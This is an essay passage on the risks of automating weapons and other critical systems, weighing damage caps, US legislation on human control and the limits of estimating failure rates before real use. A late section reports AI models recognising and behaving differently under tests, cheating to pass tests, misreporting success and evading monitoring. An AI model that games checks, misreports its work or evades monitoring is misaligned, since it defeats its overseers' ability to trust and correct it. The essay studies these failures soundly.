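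The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, which had every reason to be careful. Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Sagan found that training was often ineffective, that units failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lesson, and that safety lost out to group interests and "macho" values. He also argued that backup devices can do more harm than good. A defender of high reliability could fairly reply that none of those accidents set off a nuclear explosion.

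### People also shoot their own side

Removing automation does not eliminate self-inflicted losses, because normal accidents also happen when people make the decision to fire. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two American helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. (Perrow's entry places this in Iran in 1991.) The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots had called the helicopters on the radio and flown past to look at them. Snook, who wrote a book about the case, traced it to many small mistakes by individuals, units and the wider organisation, and thought that most of the hundreds of remedies adopted afterwards were irrelevant.

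Human approval is not necessarily safe, and automation can make human judgement worse. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread what it was doing and stalled it, and 228 people died in the crash. Scharre partly blames automation that the pilots could not follow. But people also catch errors that a machine would probably miss. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb towards a supposed radar site when they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the bomb into an empty field.

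The case against automation can hold even if machines make fewer mistakes than people. An automatic system that wrongly fires a tenth as often as a human crew still causes more self-inflicted loss if its average mistake does more than ten times the harm. The pilots over Iraq destroyed two helicopters, but their error did not spread to every other fighter.

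## The view that automation is acceptable only where its damage is capped

Other people care less about how often a machine fails than about how much a failure can destroy. They would automate a weapon or a trading program only if they could accept the worst damage it could do before it stopped. Much of their reasoning comes from Scharre's idea of damage potential, although he weighs it against a weapon's usefulness rather than making it a strict condition.

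### Kinds of cap

A cap is a limit, set in advance, on what a system can do. The simplest kind limits ammunition. Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol. If both choose their own targets and the same fault makes both choose badly, the quadcopter will do far less harm.

Limiting the area a weapon covers and how long it runs reduces the number of friendly or civilian objects it can encounter, which is why the HARM missile is safer than the Harpy drone. Scharre adds that operators may not be able to recall a Harpy in flight.

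Designers can also limit the class of target a weapon attacks. A weapon that attacks only vehicles or radars is less dangerous to civilians than one that attacks people. This cap is weaker than it looks because it often relies on the same recognition software that may be failing. It also doesn't stop a Harpy from mistaking a friendly radar for a hostile one, since both belong to the class of target it was built to attack.

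Outside war, the usual cap is on spending. A trading firm can limit how much a program may buy before it halts, and the US market access rule requires brokers to have such limits. A company that gives an AI agent a $500 prepaid card has capped its losses from bad purchases, but not from anything else the agent does.

A physical cap is more dependable than a software one. A gun cannot fire rounds that nobody loaded, but a fault or an intruder that corrupts the targeting software may corrupt a software limit too. Scharre makes a similar point about off switches. The crews of today's automatic defences are close to the weapons, have a wired connection to them and can disable them by hand. A distant supervisor has only software to work with, so a single hack could both make the weapon fire wrongly and lock the supervisor out.

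### What a cap does to an unknown failure rate

Suppose an air base next to a civilian airport is regularly attacked with rockets. Each attack kills ten people, or two if an automatic gun works as intended. If the gun fails, it does not stop the rockets and also shoots down two airliners, killing 392 people. One expert thinks the gun will fail in one attack in 20, another thinks one in 20,000, and neither can prove their estimate.

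The break-even failure probability is the chance of failure at which automating and not automating have the same expected loss. The gun saves eight lives when it works and costs 392 when it fails, so:

break-even failure probability = 8 / (8 + 392) = 1 in 50

The first expert's estimate is worse than 1 in 50 and the second's is far better, so the base cannot decide without knowing which expert is right.

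Now suppose the engineers fit steel stops that prevent the gun from turning towards the airport, and load only enough ammunition for a few bursts. At worst, the gun could then bring down one helicopter with 12 people aboard. The stops also leave a gap in the defence, so a working gun saves six lives per attack instead of eight. The break-even probability rises to 6 / (6 + 12), or 1 in 3, and both experts' estimates are well below that.

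| Average lives saved per attack | Gun fails in 1 attack in 20 | Gun fails in 1 attack in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | −12.0 | 8.0 |
| With cap | 5.1 | 6.0 |

If the second expert is right, the cap leads to two more deaths in every attack, and a commander who is sure of that expert's figure should refuse it. For everyone else, the cap is a kind of insurance, provided the engineers are right about the worst the capped gun can do. The worst case is usually easier to work out than a failure rate. But if a troop transport with 150 people aboard can fly through the gun's remaining arc, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 26 and the experts' disagreement matters again.

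### When a vehicle loses contact

With a drone or an uncrewed boat, designers also have to decide what it may do when its radio link fails. Scharre describes three settings:

- Fail-safe: the vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved, as a cruise missile does. It may defend itself by jamming or other non-lethal means, but not with lethal force.
- Fail-dangerous: the vehicle still attacks only approved targets, but it may use limited, proportionate lethal force to defend itself.
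- Fail-deadly: the vehicle may also attack targets that it finds for itself.

For example, a drone might lose contact on its way to bomb an approved radar site and then detect a missile launcher nobody knew about. On the fail-safe setting, it continues to the radar site, and if the launcher fires, the drone can only jam or dodge. On the fail-dangerous setting, it can shoot back, and on the fail-deadly setting, it can attack the launcher on sight. If the drone has misidentified a friendly launcher, the fail-deadly drone destroys it. The fail-dangerous drone does so only if it also wrongly detects an attack from the launcher.

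Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous setting might be warranted even for a military that fields no autonomous weapons for attack. The case is not overwhelming, because the drone has no one aboard and would be killing to protect equipment. He also accepts that a fail-deadly setting may sometimes be less risky overall for friendly forces. The best-known fail-deadly design is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate if a nuclear strike cut off its leaders.

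### Defence and attack

Scharre thinks supervised automatic defence is clearly valuable, because a large enough salvo of rockets or missiles can overwhelm human operators. He also thinks its present uses are narrow enough to keep the risk down. The weapons protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, fire at objects rather than people, and can be disabled by someone on the spot.

He finds the value of fully autonomous attack less clear. The main argument for it is that weapons may lose contact with their operators, but jamming rarely cuts off all communication. Capable militaries will have short-range, jam-resistant links that carry little data but enough to send a picture of a target and receive an approval. People in a crewed vehicle could then approve targets for uncrewed vehicles further forward. He doubts that autonomous weapons that target people have much military use, because attackers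 on foot move so slowly that the time a person takes to approve a shot hardly matters.

Another argument for full autonomy is that deliberately cutting the communications link would keep hackers out. Scharre calls this a strange choice. Malware can still get in during maintenance, and without the link nobody could regain control.

He wrote this in 2016, and the war in Ukraine has since given armies more reason to want drones that work without a communications link. His argument about nearby crewed vehicles suits an air force better than an infantry unit launching cheap drones from a trench. But his test still applies to both. Some failures are inevitable over a long enough period of use, so the military need must be "quite high" to justify accepting them.

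### The five-second proposal and the bills in Congress

The minimum of five seconds per target that ARI proposed in April 2026 would in effect cap speed. One operator could approve no more than 12 targets a minute, which would limit the harm a faulty system could do before someone noticed. Commanders who waived the rule would have to notify Congress, and urgent defence would be exempt.

ARI chose five seconds because research suggests that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep gaining understanding up to about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and reading traffic is probably easier than telling a missile from a friendly jet on a radar screen. ARI also writes that when operators have ten seconds or less, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, the difference between automatic and manual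 modes becomes meaningless. This is another reason to think five seconds is too short.

ARI presents the figure as a minimum and says operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The better argument for the rule may be that it reverses the burden of proof by making human approval the legal default, so anyone who wanted to remove it would have to give a reason.

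The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill takes another approach. The Arms Control Association lists requirements that include the means to supervise, stop and manually control a weapon, adequate monitoring data for operators, and records of how the weapon selected targets, but no minimum number of seconds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as banning lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." The Pentagon's directive already refers to "appropriate levels" of judgement without clearly defining them, and the bill's requirements are an attempt to do so.

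The committee took most of this from a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026), the bill would preserve operators' ability to deactivate autonomous systems by hand and direct the Pentagon to maximise its use of them. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says that before a weapon could operate without continuous monitoring, the secretary would have to find it safer than verified alternatives, notify the defence committees and allow 30 days for objections. It also says that mines and operator-supervised interceptors would be exempt from the new reviews. Mines fit awkwardly with the idea of capping damage, because each one explodes only once and in one place but may stay dangerous for years.

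In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a stricter bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

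According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the annual defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. A week later, McManus was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

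### Objections to relying on caps

An enemy who learns of a cap can plan around it. If a gun carries ammunition for six engagements, the enemy can send seven drones, and if the gun cannot fire towards the airport, the drones can approach from that side. If a military's own drones abandon unapproved targets when they lose contact, the enemy has more reason to jam them. Supporters of caps can reply that militaries keep such limits secret, and that a cap only has to stop the system until a person has checked it, not for the whole battle. A crew could reload after six engagements if those were sound, though in a large attack they might not have time.

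Commanders may also lift a cap when it is most needed. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In ARI's account of the second shootdown, the officer directing the batteries ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The officer either did not know this would happen or had forgotten.

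The proposed laws leave room for exceptions too. A Senate bill from June, published on govinfo, would require off switches only "to the maximum extent practicable." Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes the analyst Tsotniashvili, who considers the Senate committee's rules a step forward but warns that without accountability they may preserve only the appearance of human control.

Steel stops take longer to remove than a software setting takes to change, and a duty to report waivers to Congress would make commanders more hesitant to waive a cap. But Scharre notes that a state fighting for its existence may logically accept greater risks. Some waivers will therefore be sensible, and a cap can't be relied on to hold at the worst point in a war.

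Capping the damage each weapon can do also does not cap the damage a fleet can do. A Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, but a thousand Harpies with the same fault can destroy a thousand. A military could cap the number in operation at one time as well. If it launched ten at a time and checked the results before launching more, a shared fault would lead it to destroy ten wrong targets instead of a thousand. But a Harpy can fly for two and a half hours, so a hundred such batches could take more than ten days. Requiring a human to approve each shot has a similar effect, which Scharre compares to a halt in trading on a stock exchange.

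The hardest objection to answer is that caps do not limit how the other side responds. An autonomous drone that destroys one enemy radar with a single missile during a crisis may start a war. Scharre also fears a "flash war," in which the two sides' automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. He recommends that states agree on common rules, which would help if states followed them. Without such rules, the remaining option is to keep autonomous weapons out of places where a single shot could start a war, which means accepting the second group's conclusion in those places. The Senate committee's draft takes this approach to nuclear weapons, barring AI and autonomous systems from any decision to launch or detonate one. It does not bar AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Gillibrand had proposed doing so.

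## Whether failure rates can be known before real use

People who would automate only under a cap doubt that anyone can estimate a failure rate before a system faces a real opponent. In 1985, computer scientists argued about whether this was possible for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned US system of sensors, computers and weapons to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight.

### The dispute over missile-defence software

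David Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on a panel that advised the project on its computers. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the project's software. He wrote that he had no objection to military research and had done a good deal of it.

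Programmers who write software to aim weapons must assume something about how the enemy's missiles and decoys behave, and the Soviet Union could have changed both on the day of the attack. Only a nuclear war could have tested the whole system under realistic conditions. Programmers usually fix military software in the field. The Navy flew them to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such repairs. A nuclear war would have left no time for them, because Soviet missiles would have arrived in about 30 minutes, according to Adams (1990) in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*.

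Parnas also had a more general reason to distrust software. If an engineer loads a steel beam with 10 tonnes and then with 12, the results are a good guide to what 11 will do, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the bending. Software lacks this continuity, so one different digit can send a program down an untested path, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all. Even if the shield's software happened to work, he wrote, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

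John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, disagreed. In a form letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against the shield. He pointed out that the telephone company AT&T had switched on a program of 50 million lines, several times longer than the estimate for the shield, and that it had worked from the start without ever being in "battle." He argued that engineers could simulate attacks more complex and demanding than a real one, prove mathematically that parts of the program were correct, and have a computer check the proofs.

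The AT&T example is weaker than it looks. McCarthy's draft notes from three days earlier, *Computing for SDI* (1985), give the same program's length as about 10 million instructions, so the figure of 50 million may be unreliable. More importantly, AT&T knew how people used telephones, and its customers were not trying to bring down the network. Designers can make a simulated attack as heavy as they like, but it will contain only the tricks they have thought of. McCarthy seems to have seen this problem, since he wrote in the notes that the shield's programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about the enemy's weapons.

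Part of the disagreement was about how reliable the shield had to be. Parnas took literally President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." McCarthy noted that a shield did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. Adams reports a similar view from Danny Cohen, who chaired a study group on the project's computing and thought that any progress towards missile defence would be a major accomplishment. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that missiles will get through, because stopping an unknown share of them may still be better than stopping none. But it does not address the risk that the shield might fire at a harmless rocket, and its owners would need to know how likely that self-inflicted loss was.

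The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so no attack ever tested who was right.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A tester who sees no failures can ask how large *p* would have to be to make such a clean run unlikely, say less than 5 percent. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, and therefore:

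p < 3/n, with 95 percent confidence

If a system completes n uses without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the rule for safety engineers. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 uses, for example, takes 30,000 uses without a failure at 95 percent confidence, or 46,000 at 99 percent.

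Whether that is a lot of testing depends on what the system could hit by mistake. In the invented example of a ship on patrol, automatic fire saved 12 lives and 10,000 friendly aircraft passed within range. If each aircraft carries two people, automatic fire saves more lives than it takes as long as the gun wrongly fires on fewer than about 1 in 1,700 aircraft, and 5,000 passes without an error would support that. If each carries 150 people, the limit is 1 in 125,000, and the crew would need 375,000 passes without an error, which would take more than 37 patrols. They could collect this data with the gun disabled and the computer recording what it would have shot at.

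For the most demanding systems the numbers become absurd. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion missions of 10 hours each. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. If several copies run side by side, the first failure comes proportionately sooner:

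| Copies on test | Expected years until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 114,155 |
| 100 | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 114 |

Butler and Finelli of NASA thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even the times in the table are too short for a good estimate, because one failure is very little evidence.

Repairing faults as they turn up doesn't make the method practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli described, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1 percent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers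 can run each input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes about 16 months. But they warned that systems that must respond in real time seldom receive inputs so slowly or can be tested so quickly.

Because AI models can be copied cheaply, it is now easier to accumulate the hours of use needed to estimate a failure rate. A company that runs a million copies of a model can accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. It still has to notice the failures, though, and the estimate holds only if those hours resemble the use it wants to predict.

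### Tests that do not resemble use

Both calculations assume that the trials contain the same mix of situations as real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix must be identical. Their example is software that goes into a maintenance mode when it receives one particular combination of inputs. The old users never send that combination, so their records show no failures. A new user's equipment occasionally sends it, and the software fails each time, although the two mixes differ by a single input.

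In another case, a developer assured safety assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing without a jammer would not have revealed this dependence, no matter how many hours the software ran without failure.

An opponent makes failure rates much harder to estimate before real use. A fault that causes a failure by accident about once in a million inputs can cause one in nearly every attack if an enemy finds the input that triggers it. Testers can play the enemy and look for such inputs. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how the inputs testers choose compare with those a real enemy would choose.

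### The Patriot record

The failure rate of the Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq depends on whether one counts firings or encounters with friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that 18 percent of firings hit friendly aircraft and called the rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the system, put the number of possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions, so the rate per encounter was far lower.

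If each of the 60 batteries had observed each of the 41,000 coalition flights, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and two shootdowns would mean one failure in about 1.2 million encounters. An officer deciding whether to trust a recommendation to fire should care about the 18 percent, while planners deciding how many aircraft to send past how many batteries need the rate per encounter. Pilots might prefer the rate per flight, which was about 1 in 20,000.

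If the Patriots had shot down a friendly aircraft in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, they would have destroyed 246 of them. Testers could easily have missed a failure rate that high, because a Patriot with that rate would have had a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 test passes without an error. To rule it out, the Army would have needed 30,000 error-free passes in conditions resembling the war.

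The benefits are hard to measure too. Patriots engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Nine successes out of nine is an excellent record, but it is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 28 percent. (With so few trials 3/n is a little rough, and would give 33 percent.)

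One cause of the shootdowns was already known, however. Friendly aircraft identify themselves to a battery by answering its radio signals with a code, and this identification system worked very badly. The board said it had also worked badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it. So the Army could have known before the war that the risk was serious, even if it couldn't have quantified it.

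Other causes would have been harder to foresee. The Army had designed the largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The second shootdown began with a false missile track, which Scharre attributes to electromagnetic interference, possibly caused by the Army's unusual arrangement of its radars. Thousands of test passes with the radars in their normal places might never have produced it.

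### Two estimates of the Shuttle's safety

Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He remarked that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Everyone at NASA had the same flight record, and it was nearly useless for choosing between the estimates. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. NASA had a 79 percent chance of completing the previous 24 flights safely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and an almost 100 percent chance if it was 1 in 100,000. The 3/n rule would have supported only the claim that the risk was below 1 in 8. By the time NASA retired the shuttles, two of their 135 missions had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

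The engineers relied on how the parts behaved, not on a count of flights. They knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier missions. Feynman criticised NASA for treating the safe return of those missions as evidence that the erosion was acceptable, when the design did not allow for any. Near misses like these are more informative than a count of flights without failure, if people treat them as warnings.

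This gives some hope of estimating failure rates in advance. Knowledge of the parts was good enough to tell a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000, but telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million this way would be much harder. Some weapons near civilian air routes would need that precision.

### What a proof covers

The 3/n rule does not apply to whatever a machine-checked proof covers, because the proof establishes that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, not just the tested ones. In 1985 Parnas thought that programmers were far from being able to write such proofs even for small systems, and he devoted one of the eight essays to arguing that proofs could not make the shield reliable.

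McCarthy was right that proving programs correct had a future, but he was too pessimistic about small systems. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took specialists years, but AI models can now write many proofs of this kind, so the labor required is falling quickly.

A proof is only as reliable as its specification and assumptions. The original seL4 proof, for instance, assumed that the hardware worked. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes two gaps that the computer scientist Ion Stoica and his colleagues have identified. A requirement gap occurs when people want something they never wrote down, and a model gap occurs when the software encounters conditions its testers did not assume.

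Stoica describes an AI agent that made a simple database run about six times faster and passed all its tests. The agent had noticed a pattern in the test data, so it stopped storing anything and calculated the expected answers instead. Nobody had written down that a database must store what users give it, and real users' data would not have followed the pattern. A proof can have the same gaps as a test, since it also starts from what somebody wrote down.

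Engineers could prove that an automatic gun's software never orders fire outside a fixed arc or after the crew has switched it off, and that it stops after a set number of rounds. To prove that the gun never fires on a friendly aircraft, they would need a definition of a friendly aircraft in terms of radar signals. The closest they could come might be to prove that the gun never fires on an aircraft if the battery has received the right code from it. In 2003 that proof would have held and the Tornado could still have been shot down, because the identification system had failed. A definition is even harder to write for a machine-learning system that recognises aircraft from examples.

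Proofs about software are most useful to people who favour caps on ammunition or spending. The fault that a software cap is meant to contain may also disable the cap. If engineers can prove that no other part of the program can change the cap, most of that worry goes away, though a hardware fault could still defeat it.

### AI models that recognise tests

Unlike ordinary software, AI models can notice that they are being tested, which is a worry for testers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

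A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In automated safety audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found these signs in 43 percent of the audits, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Anthropic wrote that the internals of another model, Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

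Other researchers have measured how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, with conflicting results. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing this awareness made a model do more covert harm, and strengthening it made the model do less. Tests would then make a model look safer than it is. peralice (2026) found something similar in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls this work, done in a few days on one task, very tentative.

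OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite bias in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results a great deal if the information was right and worsened them if it was wrong. They suggest that models often guess the purpose of a test, and that wrong guesses may explain much of the gap.

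Tests seem to overstate or understate failure rates depending on the model and the test, so developers can't correct the results by multiplying them by a fixed number. Running more trials doesn't remove the bias. If a model does nothing wrong in 10,000 tests, its failure rate in tests is probably below 3 in 10,000, but its rate in real use could be well above or below that.

### Using earlier evidence and starting small

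The best reply is that people almost never know as little as the 3/n rule assumes. Ladkin and Littlewood point to research that combines a clean operating record with other evidence, including evidence that a program has no faults.

Suppose design reviews, proofs and experience with similar programs make engineers 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and it then gets through *n* trials without failing. Let *u* be the chance that a faulty version would have survived those *n* trials. The chance of a failure in the next *n* trials is then:

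0.1 × u × (1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1 × u)

If engineers start out 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, and it then gets through *n* trials without failing, the chance that it fails in the next *n* is at most about 2.6 percent, whatever the unknown failure rate *u* of a faulty program. A faulty program that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably get through the next *n* trials too. If the engineers had started out thinking every failure rate equally likely, the chance would be about 50 percent. The earlier evidence behind their confidence therefore makes a large difference, provided the 90 percent is justified. High confidence can be misplaced, as it was among NASA's managers.

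This is an argument for gradual release. A navy could let an automatic system handle 1,000 exposures under close supervision, then another 1,000, then 2,000, doubling the total each time. The total would pass a million after ten doublings. With the same 90 percent starting confidence, the chance of a failure in any one stage would be at most about 2.6 percent. If the system failed early, few units would be using it and people would be watching it closely.

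In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations between users and an older model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Because the conversations were real, the new model suspected a test about as rarely as it did in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from its release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

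That is much better than the thousandfold disagreement at NASA, but for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall. The forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed noticeably. The worst miss was for a form of cheating that the researchers call "calculator hacking." The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

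The researchers expected the method to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of replies, which is also what 3/n gives for 100,000 trials. A rarer fault could still appear thousands of times in a few hundred million conversations. That may be tolerable for rude answers, but not for serious attacks on people's computers.

Once a system is in use, people can measure its failures directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. About 170 cases of each kind is enough for a good estimate of these rates without waiting for a disaster.

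All of this works best for systems that people use often, in conditions that change slowly, and whose failures they can survive. AI coding tools meet these conditions fairly well. An air-defence battery meets them only in part, since it can track friendly aircraft throughout peacetime but won't face an enemy's tricks until war. An enemy who finds a flaw during a small early deployment also has a reason to keep quiet about it until the whole force depends on the system. The events that a missile shield or an automatic nuclear response is built for have no small, survivable version, so Parnas's argument still looks right for these systems.

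To settle the matter for other systems, developers and armed forces would have to record their predicted failure rates before release and compare them with what happened, counting exposures as well as accidents. Williams and colleagues have done this for conversations. A similar record for drones and air defences would be far more valuable, particularly if it separated failures caused by an enemy from ordinary ones. If most forecasts were within a factor of five even against an enemy, there would be much less reason to insist on a cap wherever the estimated risk was low. If forecasts were commonly wrong by a factor of 20 or more, and most of those were too optimistic, the sceptics would be right. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft bill could supply the failures for this record, but someone would also have to keep the forecasts.

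## Whether failures happen singly or all at once

Suppose a navy has 100 uncrewed boats, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing badly during a campaign. On average, one boat will fail per campaign, whether the boats fail singly or all at once. The navy could therefore know the failure rate exactly and still not know how bad its worst campaign might be.

If the failures are independent, meaning that one boat's failure makes another's no more likely, the navy has about a 37 percent chance of losing no boats, about the same chance of losing exactly one, and about 1 chance in 1,900 of losing six or more. But if all the boats run the same program with the same fault, and there is a 1 percent chance that something in the campaign triggers it in every boat, the navy has a 99 percent chance of losing none and a 1 percent chance of losing all 100. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode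 failures.

A fleet whose boats share a fault usually looks safer than it is. Over 20 campaigns it has an 82 percent chance of losing no boats, while a fleet whose boats fail separately would probably lose about 20.

Most real fleets face both independent and shared risks, but a small shared risk is enough to determine the worst case. If nine-tenths of each boat's risk comes from its own worn parts and one-tenth from a fault in the common software, the average loss is still about one boat. But the chance of losing all 100 is about 1 in 1,000, compared with practically zero if failures were fully independent.

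### Shared faults and shared triggers

Copies of a program follow the same instructions, so an input that misleads one will usually mislead them all. People make some of the same errors because they share training or orders, but they differ in experience, tiredness and where they are looking, so one gunner may notice what another missed.

A shared fault does harm everywhere at once only if something triggers it everywhere at once. The Patriot batteries of 2003 presumably shared many weaknesses, but the two wrongful shootdowns were separate incidents because the circumstances behind them did not arise at every battery at the same time. Other triggers reach many machines at once, such as a particular date, an enemy's trick that works on every copy, or a bad update like the one from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

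One advantage of identical machines is that a single correction repairs them all, but this helps only if someone finds the fault before something triggers it.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults by having several teams write the same program, running the versions side by side, and using the answer that most of them give. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

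In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests.

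Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same input, and in two of those cases eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 cases in which two or more failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that compilers and testing catch one-off slips but leave common misconceptions. If so, more testing would improve each program but make its remaining failures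 more like those of the other programs.

Students wrote the programs, which were short, though the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may help much less than people calculate when they assume failures are independent, not that it is useless.

Butler and Finelli went further, arguing that no practical experiment could show that versions of a highly reliable program fail independently. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, two would fail together about once in 3 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the system would be about 300 times less reliable than its designers thought, yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

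They thought redundancy made more sense for hardware that wears out than for software, because engineers can put spare parts in separate casings with separate power supplies. Separating two programmers doesn't prevent them from having the same mistaken idea.

### Different AI models with similar mistakes

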